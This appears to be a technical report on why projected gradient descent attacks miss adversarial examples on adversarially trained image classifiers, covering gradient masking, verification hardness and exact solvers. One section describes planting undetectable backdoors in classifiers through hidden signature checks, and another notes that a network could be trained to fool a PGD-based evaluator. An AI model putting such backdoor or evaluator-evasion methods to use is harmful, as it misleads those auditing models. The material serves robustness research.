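# Why gradient attacks fail on adversarially trained networks when gradients are not masked

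## PGD attacks, adversarial training and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. The best-studied case is image classification, where a change to the pixels that a person would barely notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Algorithms that search for such changes are called attacks, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images.

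PGD often fails to find an adversarial example against an adversarially trained network. For some images, none exists within the permitted perturbation size. For others, one exists but PGD misses it, sometimes even when the gradients it follows are correct. A PGD evaluation counts both kinds of image as safe, so it overestimates robustness when PGD misses an adversarial example. Nearly all the evidence on these misses comes from image classifiers with a limit on the change to each pixel, so it may not apply to text, sound or other kinds of change.

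### Logits, budget and loss

A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and computes one score for each of its C classes. These scores z₁, …, z_C are called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The true class is denoted y.

The perturbation budget ε caps the change: no pixel may move further than ε from its original value. The largest change to any one pixel is the ℓ∞ norm of the change, and the images within the budget form a box around x, the ℓ∞ ball:

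$$S(x) = \{x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\}$$

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually allow ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, also written 8/255. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that a person can easily see.

An attacker cares about a yes-or-no question: does the network misclassify the image? The answer offers no slope to climb, since almost any tiny change to a pixel leaves it as it was. Attacks therefore raise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that tends to grow as the network comes closer to an error. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give the two common choices in terms of logits:

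$$\text{cross-entropy} = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i} \qquad\qquad \text{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The margin is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so a positive margin means misclassification. Suppose the network assigns a picture of a cat logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for frog. The margin is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5 and the cross-entropy is about 0.23.

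The two losses can rank images differently. Suppose the correct class is cat. If the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.9 for dog and 1.9 for frog, the network is right and the cross-entropy is about 1.03. If they are 2.0, 2.1 and −3.0, the network wrongly predicts dog, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.75. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the first image, even though the network classifies it correctly.

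### The PGD step

PGD starts at the original image or at a random point in the box and repeats a single update. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use for the ℓ∞ ball, it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss L rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function throws away the size of each number and keeps its direction. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient then moves by the step size α, and the projection Π returns to the box any pixel that has left it. (The update climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.)

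Suppose three pixels have original values of 100, 150 and 200, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size α of 2. The pixels must then stay within 92 to 108, 142 to 158 and 192 to 208, respectively. After a few steps the attack has reached (107, 145, 200), where the gradient is (0.03, −0.4, 0.0001). The step uses only the signs (+, −, +), so it leads to (109, 143, 202). The first pixel is now outside its range, and projection returns it to 108, which gives (108, 143, 202). The third pixel moved as far as the second although its gradient was four thousand times smaller. Ignoring the gradient's size makes α easy to choose, but a tiny gradient with the wrong sign then moves its pixel as far in the wrong direction as a large one would.

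These settings also limit how far the search can move. A pixel needs eight steps of size 2 to cross its range of 16. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps for training on CIFAR-10 and twenty for their hardest test.

PGD's end point depends on where it starts, so evaluators usually run it several times from different random points, calling each run a restart. Gowal and colleagues describe the procedure as an outer loop over restarts and an inner loop over steps. It keeps the best image found so far and can stop as soon as the network misclassifies one. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

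### Training against the attack

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, finding the image in the box with the highest loss, and the defender chooses weights that minimize that loss. Computing the inner maximum exactly for a large network would take too long during training, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the images PGD returns.

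Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut. If the loss is smooth, the weight gradient at a true inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly here, because common network units put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues report that the training loss still fell steadily. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

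Madry et al. conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD does, since many random restarts ended at similar values. They conceded that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that PGD does not reach. Restarts cannot rule these out, because if every run misses the same small region, the runs will end at similar losses that are all below the true maximum.

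Adversarial training inherits the weaknesses of the attack in its inner loop. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training against a single-step attack can reach a low training loss in two very different ways. The network's loss may be low throughout the box around each image, or it may curve so sharply near the image that a single linear step misses images with much higher loss elsewhere in the box.

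### True robustness and search failure

A failed PGD attack on an image does not show whether the box contains no adversarial example (true robustness) or contains at least one that the attack did not find (search failure).

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the difference into a formula. Let the true adversarial risk be the average loss at the worst image in each box, and the surrogate risk the average loss at the image that a particular attack returns. The first minus the second is the network's "obscurity" to that attack. If the loss simply counts errors, the formula rearranges to

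measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + obscurity.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can miss adversarial examples but can't find ones that don't exist. If 50 images out of 100 survive PGD, but 5 of those 50 have adversarial examples that PGD missed, the evaluator reports 50% when the true figure is 45%. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the altered image, but a failed attack doesn't show that an image is robust unless there is also a proof.

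The missed images can be numerous even when nothing about the network is exotic. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, gave a CIFAR-10 network an unusually strong penalty on large weights, with no adversarial training at all. It kept 7.11% accuracy against five steps of PGD and less than 0.1% against a hundred. Here the attack had merely stopped too early. (Their budget capped the Euclidean length of the change instead of each pixel.)

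The clearest record for adversarially trained networks is a public contest, *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which released the weights of one MNIST network and invited attacks on it. A single run of 100-step PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 92.52%. Fifty restarts reduced it to 89.62%, and by August 2021 the best submission had reached 88.00% on the same network. The gap between 92.52% and 88.00% on 10,000 test images means that the single run failed on at least 452 digits for which an adversarial example existed within the budget. The leaderboard does not show why it failed on them, and 88.00% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

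On CIFAR-10 the known gap is narrower. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists 44.04% as the lowest known robust accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues, who reported 45.8%. It also lists a slightly different accuracy on unaltered images, 87.14% rather than 87.3%, so the two robustness figures may not describe identical weights. Most entries in the ranking have no proof of robustness. One of the few exceptions is a five-layer network that is provably robust on 32.24% of images and has a measured robust accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The trade-off is that it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

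### Obfuscated gradients

When a gradient attack finds no adversarial example, gradient masking is usually suspected. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which used it for defences that build a model without useful gradients. The paper's example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar stored one. Its output jumps from label to label with no slope in between, but it still has adversarial examples, and attackers can find them on a smoother copy of the model and use them against the original.

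In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a special case of gradient masking that results from how the defence is built and comes in three types.

Gradients are shattered when they are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel either alters nothing or flips a digit, so an attack has no derivative to follow. Its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used the encoding to compute the network's output but replaced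 it with a smooth ramp to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, below that of adversarial training without the encoding.

Stochastic gradients change from one call to the next because the defence uses random numbers. Xie and colleagues resized each image at random and padded it with a random border before classification, so a gradient for one resizing gives little information about the next. The strongest attack they tested left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

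Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence chains so many computations that the derivative shrinks towards zero or grows too large to use on its way back to the pixels. PixelDefend, for example, "purifies" an image with a generative model, a network that has learned which images are likely, before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient to bypass the long chain and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

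Adversarial training with PGD was one of two defences whose claimed accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. They judged that the method, from Mądry and colleagues, does not obfuscate gradients, because their attacks made progress and the original evaluation had included tests for masking. They admit that such tests may not catch every case. If they are right, the small later drop in that network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, to about 44%, occurred because earlier attacks had missed some adversarial examples even though the gradients were usable.

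### Two meanings of masking

Other researchers define gradient masking more broadly. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Under this definition, a gradient can be masked even if it is not missing, random or badly scaled.

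The choice of definition hardly matters for the defence that Zhang and colleagues attacked, because its gradients are random, and random gradients count as masked under any definition. The defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", adds random noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers through a sorting rule. Zhang and colleagues averaged out the randomness and computed their attack on a version that used a plain mean instead of the sorting rule. Together with more steps and a different loss, these changes cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%, on a sample of 100 images. Gradients are also masked under any definition in their textbook example, a classifier so confident that its loss and gradient round to zero.

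The definitions disagree about a toy example from *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020). A classifier has one input and two logits, z₁ for the true class and z₂ for the wrong one. The attack starts at 0, can move anywhere between −2 and +2, and tries to increase the margin z₂ − z₁. Suppose that at 0 the slope of z₂ is −1 and the slope of −z₁ is +3, so the margin's slope is +2. The attack then moves right and ends at +2, where the network is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, where z₂ exceeds z₁, and the attack would have reached it by following the slope of z₂ alone.

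Every gradient in this example is exact, repeatable and of ordinary size, so the example shows none of the three types of obfuscation described by Athalye and colleagues. It still counts as masked by the standard of Zhang and colleagues, because the gradient leads away from the only adversarial example. Ma and colleagues call the effect a new type of gradient masking and stress that it occurs without obfuscated gradients. The toy example proves only that such a case is possible, and finding out how often real networks resemble it takes experiments.

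Other papers use "gradient masking" in a similar way. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) attributes masking to label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class slightly less than full confidence. It describes this as a new category of masking that need not involve shattered, random or vanishing gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients as masked if they are small, noisy or point in the wrong direction, or if they come with a poorly conditioned Hessian, which means that the loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others.

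The broad definition is reasonable for someone who wants to break a defence, because any misleading gradient calls for a better attack, but it explains failures poorly. If "masked" means that the gradient does not lead to the adversarial examples, then nearly every search failure counts as masking by definition, and the mechanism remains unknown. The rest of this report therefore uses "gradient masking" in the narrow sense, to mean that the gradients an attack receives are missing, incorrect, random, or too small or too large to use.

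The line between gradient masking and other attack failures is not perfectly sharp. Athalye and colleagues' account of shattered gradients includes differentiable operations where following the gradient does not maximise the loss globally. Read literally, that clause would count the toy example as masking, so the narrow meaning leaves it out. The narrow meaning still covers the sharp curvature that single-step adversarial training can produce, where the gradient is accurate over such a short distance that it is in effect incorrect for a step of any practical size. There is no agreed threshold for that distance, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree for all networks. Most disputed cases are easier to classify. If the gradient is accurate over the length of a step and the attack still ends in the wrong part of the box, the failure is not masking.

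## What theory says about missed adversarial examples

An accurate gradient can lead an attack to the wrong part of the box because it describes the loss only near the point where the attack computes it. Gradient ascent can therefore miss a much higher loss elsewhere in the box. Results from complexity theory and cryptography show that for some networks, under standard assumptions, no other fast method would succeed either.

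### Stationary points

A concave function is shaped like a single dome, so an attack that climbs in small enough steps reaches the top. A neural network's loss, as a function of the image, is generally not concave. It can have many peaks, and an attack that starts on the slope of a low peak usually ends there. Gradient ascent therefore guarantees at best a stationary point, where following the slope gives no further gain inside the box. That point may be the highest in the box, a lower peak, or a level spot that is not a peak. PGD with a fixed step size does not guarantee even a stationary point, because a pixel that always moves by α can hop back and forth across a maximum.

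The positive results are also about local maxima. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a two-layer network with a quadratic loss, projected gradient ascent very probably reaches a local maximum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The result does not guarantee that this is the global maximum.

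Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure how far an attack still is from a stationary point. Let x⁰ be the original image, δ the perturbation so far and g the gradient of the loss at x⁰ + δ. Their measure is

$$c = \max_{x' \in S(x^0)} \langle x' - (x^0 + \delta),\, g \rangle = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g \rangle$$

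The angle brackets mean "multiply pixel by pixel and add up", and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The quantity c is the most the loss could still rise within the box if its slope stayed the same everywhere. Under that assumption, the largest possible rise from the original image is ε‖g‖₁, reached when every pixel is at its limit in the direction that increases the loss. The current perturbation already provides ⟨δ, g⟩ of that rise, and c is the remainder.

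Each pixel contributes ε|gᵢ| − δᵢgᵢ to c, and this contribution is never negative. So c is zero only if every pixel either has a zero gradient or is at its limit in the uphill direction. If masking makes the whole gradient round to zero, c is zero before the attack takes its first step.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of one variant of adversarial training, takes a clearly positive c to mean that the attack has not settled. The study considers an attack on a single pixel with enough steps to reach its limit. If c is still positive at the end, the steps must have changed direction along the way, which suggests a rugged loss surface.

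A value near zero is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and sorted the resulting images into twenty groups, with c ranging from 0 to 0.1. The network had lower accuracy and higher average loss on groups with lower c. But when they followed 20 individual images step by step, c fell towards zero while the loss levelled off at very different values. Wang and colleagues regard this as an advantage of c over the loss, because c puts all images on one scale. However, an evaluator can't tell from a c near zero alone whether the attack missed an adversarial example with a higher loss.

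### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, and an attack may change them by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1. The margin is

$$m = -1 + 0.5a - 0.2b + 4\max(0,\, b - 0.5)$$

A network with three hidden units can compute this function. The network classifies the original image correctly, since m = −1 at (0, 0). The last term is zero until b passes 0.5, then rises steeply.

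At the original image the margin's slope is 0.5 in a and −0.2 in b, so PGD raises a and lowers b. With a step size of 0.25 it takes four steps to reach a corner of the box:

| Step | (a, b) | Margin m | Stationarity measure c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −1.000 | 0.700 |
| 1 | (0.25, −0.25) | −0.825 | 0.525 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.650 | 0.350 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.75) | −0.475 | 0.175 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.300 | 0 |

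In the last row, ε‖g‖₁ is 1 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.7 and ⟨δ, g⟩ is 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.7, so c = 0. The margin has risen by 0.7 but is still negative, so the predicted label has not changed. But at (1, 1) the margin is −1 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 2 = 1.3, so the network misclassifies that point. Adversarial examples fill slightly more than a tenth of the box, and PGD has moved away from all of them.

Nothing is wrong with the gradients, which are exact, repeatable, far from zero and constant along the path. Extra steps would not help, because the attack would stay at (1, −1). Switching from the margin m to cross-entropy would not help either, because with two classes the cross-entropy is log(1 + eᵐ), which rises whenever m does.

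A second network has the same margin without the last term, so m = −1 + 0.5a − 0.2b. Its highest margin in the box is −0.3, at (1, −1), so it is robust. PGD started from the original image passes through the same points on both networks, with the same losses and gradients, so no statistic computed from that run (including c, the loss change and the gradient size) can distinguish the failed search on the first network from the robustness of the second. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs information from elsewhere in the box.

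Restarts can supply a starting point with b above 0.5, where the slope in b is +3.8 and PGD climbs to (1, 1). If a run starts with b below 0.5, PGD goes down to b = −1. A uniformly random start has b above 0.5 with probability 0.25, so a single run with enough steps succeeds a quarter of the time. Five restarts find an adversarial example with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76, and twenty with probability about 0.997.

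Random restarts quickly become less effective as more pixels are involved. Suppose the steep part of the margin appears only where k pixels are all above 0.5, and the slope elsewhere leads away from it. A random start lands in that region with probability 0.25ᵏ. For k = 10, that is about one in a million, and a 50% chance of success would require about 700,000 restarts. Ten is a small fraction of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. However, real networks may not have such sharp, independent thresholds, and the region from which PGD climbs to an adversarial example may be much wider than in this example.

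To prove that their training method converges, Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly concave in each box, which means that it curves downwards at some minimum rate. This rules out the problem, because any point with c = 0 is then the highest in the box. The two-pixel margin does not satisfy this assumption. A straight line from (1, −1) at the current slope gives a margin of −0.7 at (1, 1). Under strong concavity the true value would be lower than that, but it is 1.3.

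Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) cannot meet the requirement. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each one, so inside a region the margin and the cross-entropy can be straight or curve upwards, but not downwards.

### The hardness of an exact answer

A complete search is easy for the two-pixel network because only the ReLU in the last term ever switches, which leaves two cases to check. The margin is linear in each case, with a maximum of −0.3 where b is at most 0.5 and 1.3 where b is at least 0.5. An exact solver, a program that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, can treat any ReLU network this way, but n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ cases.

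The number of cases that can occur is smaller but still grows fast. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. For one hidden layer of 100 units, this bound is about 10⁴ regions with two inputs and 10²⁰ with ten.

A better algorithm might skip most of the cases, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, where verifying means deciding whether some input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets others. Deciding whether this box contains an image with a positive margin is one such problem. Solutions to problems in the class NP are quick to check, and a fast method for solving any NP-complete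 problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false conditions of which at least one must hold, and the puzzle is to satisfy all the clauses at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

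$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

This is 0 if all three conditions are false and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up the y values, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. Deciding whether any input reaches that sum therefore solves the puzzle.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added units to force each input x close to 0 or 1. The units compute max(0, η − x) + max(0, x − 1 + η) for a small number η, and the output has to lie between 0 and η. These units don't work, because x = 0.5 gives an output of 0, which is allowed. With every input at 0.5, the conditions in each clause add up to 1.5, so even a formula with no solution passes.

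Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws of this sort in the proof and a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP, and repaired both. The result still holds, and they showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

This hardness also limits attacks. If a fast attack found an adversarial example whenever one existed, its failure would prove that there was none, so the attack would be a fast exact solver. If P ≠ NP, then, every polynomial-time attack misses adversarial examples on some networks. PGD's weakness in the two-pixel example is one case of this limit, although an exact solver can handle that example easily.

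The hard networks do not appear to depend on delicately balanced weights that would never occur in practice. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considered weights between −1 and 1 and added random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The paper shows that no exact solver runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

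The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment breaks at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. The highest output of Soltanalian's network is above a threshold in one case and below it in the other, and its distance from the threshold grows with the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise grows more slowly, so it almost never changes the answer. The theorem is still about the worst starting network, and Soltanalian says it does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

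Katz and colleagues likewise expected their solver to perform badly in the worst case but found that it performed quite reasonably in practice. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which meant up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the solver still proved several safety properties because it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

### Adversarial examples hidden by cryptography

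Cryptography gives a way to build the hard networks that NP-completeness only implies exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this by adding a digital signature scheme to any classifier. In such a scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.

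The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It runs the original classifier and also checks the signature, and if the signature is valid, it changes the output. The holder of the secret key can therefore change the output for any input by signing the message part and writing the signature into the other part. In the paper's example of a bank that buys a loan classifier, the change to the input could be limited to the last few digits of the requested amount.

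Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with a full description of the network. If the original is perfectly robust, every input to the altered version has an adversarial example, but no efficient attack can find any of them. PGD would fail on every input, with any loss, any step size and any feasible number of restarts. This guarantee assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist, as does most of modern cryptography. The perfectly robust original is an idealization, since no standard image classifier is perfectly robust.

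Someone who inspects the weights may be able to see the signature check, although they could not exploit it. Goldwasser and colleagues also give constructions in which inspecting the weights reveals nothing, for networks with one hidden layer of random weights where training adjusts only the output layer. The trainer draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction built in, and moving an input slightly along that direction changes its classification.

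In one version, the claim that no efficient test can detect the tampering depends on the hardness of lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Another version, for ReLUs, depends on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, which is finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables.

However, a network can hide a backdoor without hiding its adversarial examples. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An ordinary attack could therefore succeed against that network without discovering the backdoor. So of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, only the one with signatures shows that a search for adversarial examples can fail completely.

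Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of secrecy for the reverse kind of error, where the hidden examples are pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A that reduces its dimension. The trainer picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s and draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the output.

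In one test with 100 inputs and a first layer of 30 units, the secret vector gave Az a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without the secret, the best of three search algorithms reached a length of 0.13. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can come close to the secret vector.

Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, although nobody planted them and no efficient algorithm can find them. But the theorem applies only if the first layer stays random and unchanged during training, the inputs are whole numbers, and the later layers always keep different signals apart. It does not cover a typical image classifier, which trains its first layer and ends by compressing thousands of values into ten logits.

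### From special networks to trained ones

None of these results predicts how often PGD misses adversarial examples on a network produced by ordinary adversarial training. NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of every size, and a method that fails on those may work well on the ones people train. The weights encode a logic formula in the 3-SAT proofs and a working signature check in the signature construction. Nobody has shown that training on photographs with gradient descent produces comparable weights.

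Nobody has ruled out that training produces networks with well-hidden adversarial examples, either. The training objective would not prevent this, because an adversarial example that PGD never reaches adds nothing to the training loss. Whether it happens is an empirical question.

The public MNIST contest provides a little evidence, since fifty restarts broke 290 more digits than a single run did. Restarts would not have found cryptographically hidden examples, so the single run's misses on those digits resemble the two-pixel example more than the signature construction.

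## Exact solvers that find what PGD missed

The public MNIST contest reveals that PGD missed an adversarial example only if another attack finds one. Running an exact solver on all the images where PGD failed counts every miss on that network, provided the solver finishes.

### From a network to a mixed-integer program

Linear programming finds the highest value of a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities, and standard software solves even large problems of this kind quickly. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used it to search for adversarial examples in ReLU networks.

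Most of the translation is immediate. The limits on the pixels are linear inequalities, and each layer's weighted sums are linear equations. Only the ReLUs need extra work. Suppose a ReLU has input v and output r, and v always stays between a negative number l and a positive number u for images in the box. The program gives this ReLU a binary variable s and four inequalities:

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge v, \qquad r \le u\,s, \qquad r \le v - l(1 - s), \qquad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

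If s = 0, the first and third inequalities force r to be 0, and the second then requires v to be at most 0. If s = 1, the second and fourth force r to equal v, and the first requires v to be at least 0. So the ReLU is off when s = 0 and on when s = 1. Once every s has a value, the network is linear, and finding the highest margin for that on-off pattern is an ordinary linear program.

In the two-pixel example, only one ReLU switches. Its input, v = b − 0.5, ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, and its two values of s correspond to the two cases in the complete search of that network.

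To avoid trying every pattern, solvers first let each s take any value between 0 and 1, which is called a relaxation. In the example, the relaxed inequalities allow r to be as high as 0.25(b + 1), so the relaxed margin is at most 0.5a + 0.8b. Its maximum is 1.3 at (1, 1), where s = 1, so this point is a real adversarial example. Solving a single linear program finds the corner that PGD moved away from, because the relaxed inequalities cover the ReLU's whole range, while the gradient at the original image describes only its off state.

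In larger networks, the relaxed solution often contains fractional values of s, which don't correspond to anything the network can compute. The solver then picks a ReLU, splits the problem into an "on" branch and an "off" branch, and relaxes the remaining variables in each. Relaxing can't lower the maximum margin, so if the relaxed margin in a branch is negative, the branch contains no adversarial example and the solver can discard it without splitting it further. This procedure is called branch and bound.

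Tjeng and colleagues sped up the search by first computing tight bounds l and u. A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the box needs no binary variable, and the solver can ignore a wrong class whose logit can never be the highest. In one of their adversarially trained networks, only 546 of the 4,804 ReLUs on average could switch within a box.

### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues trained two of the MNIST networks they tested on PGD adversarial examples, with an added penalty on large weights. They tested both with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The smaller network had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the solver finished on all 10,000 test images. PGD gave an error rate of 9.03%, but the exact rate was 9.74%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for 71 images.

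PGD failed on 9,097 images, and 71 of them, less than 1%, had an adversarial example in the box. But excluding the 402 images that the network misclassified without any attack, only 572 images had an adversarial example in the box, so PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable images. It succeeded on the other 501, so the network's gradients were usable in general, although this does not rule out masking around particular images.

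Timeouts made the result less certain for the larger network, which had two convolutional layers. PGD gave an error rate of 4.10%. The solver found adversarial examples for 4.21% of images (counting those already misclassified) but hit its 20-minute limit on another 3%. PGD therefore missed between 11 and 311 vulnerable images, or 3% to 50% of all vulnerable images.

Misses were more common at larger budgets, but Tjeng and colleagues measured this on networks trained for certification. Instead of running PGD during training, certification training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so that robustness is easier to prove afterwards. The solver finished on every image for four such networks, which shared one architecture:

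| Budget ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Images PGD missed | Share of vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 | 43% |

The rows differ in more than the budget, since each network was trained for its own budget and the error on unaltered images rises from 1.89% to 26.13%. The last row is still striking because PGD missed more than four in ten of the vulnerable images on a network where an exact answer was available.

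To see which images PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues also found the smallest change to each vulnerable image that causes an error and compared its size with the budget. PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded when this change was far below the budget, but its success rate fell sharply as the change approached the budget. Their explanation is that a nearby adversarial example usually comes with many others in the box, so PGD can reach one of them from many starting points. If the nearest one is almost at the limit, adversarial examples probably fill only a small part of the box, and PGD can reach them from few starting points.

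Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this pattern to fool an evaluator by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. The network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable.

### An "eight" that a solver turned into a "two"

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversarial example that PGD missed. The original image was a handwritten eight, number 1,365 in the MNIST test set, and each pixel could change by at most 0.1. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exact solver using the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues then found an image within the same limit that the network classified as a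 two.

The network was trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), a kind of certification training. Layer by layer, IBP computes lower and upper limits on every unit's value over the whole box, then trains the network on the worst logits those limits allow. The training did not use PGD, so this case shows that PGD can miss an adversarial example even on a network that never adapted to it.

To see why PGD had failed, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, with one axis pointing towards PGD's best image and the other towards the solver's. They inferred two causes. First, they argued that PGD with fixed-size steps can bounce between the edges of the allowed region without landing in the corner, which was the only place the adversarial examples lay. Second, they saw that across much of the region the gradient pushed PGD towards its own failed image and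 away from the adversarial examples.

However, PGD bounces only if the gradient changes sign on the way to a corner of the box. With the sign-based update described earlier, a pixel that overshoots its limit goes back exactly to the limit, so PGD can reach a corner, as it did in the two-pixel example. The misleading gradient direction therefore seems the more basic cause, and it also makes PGD fail in that example. The only support for either cause here is visual, from a plot of a single plane in a space of 784 pixels. Gowal and colleagues did not repeat the attack with shrinking steps to see whether it would then find the two.

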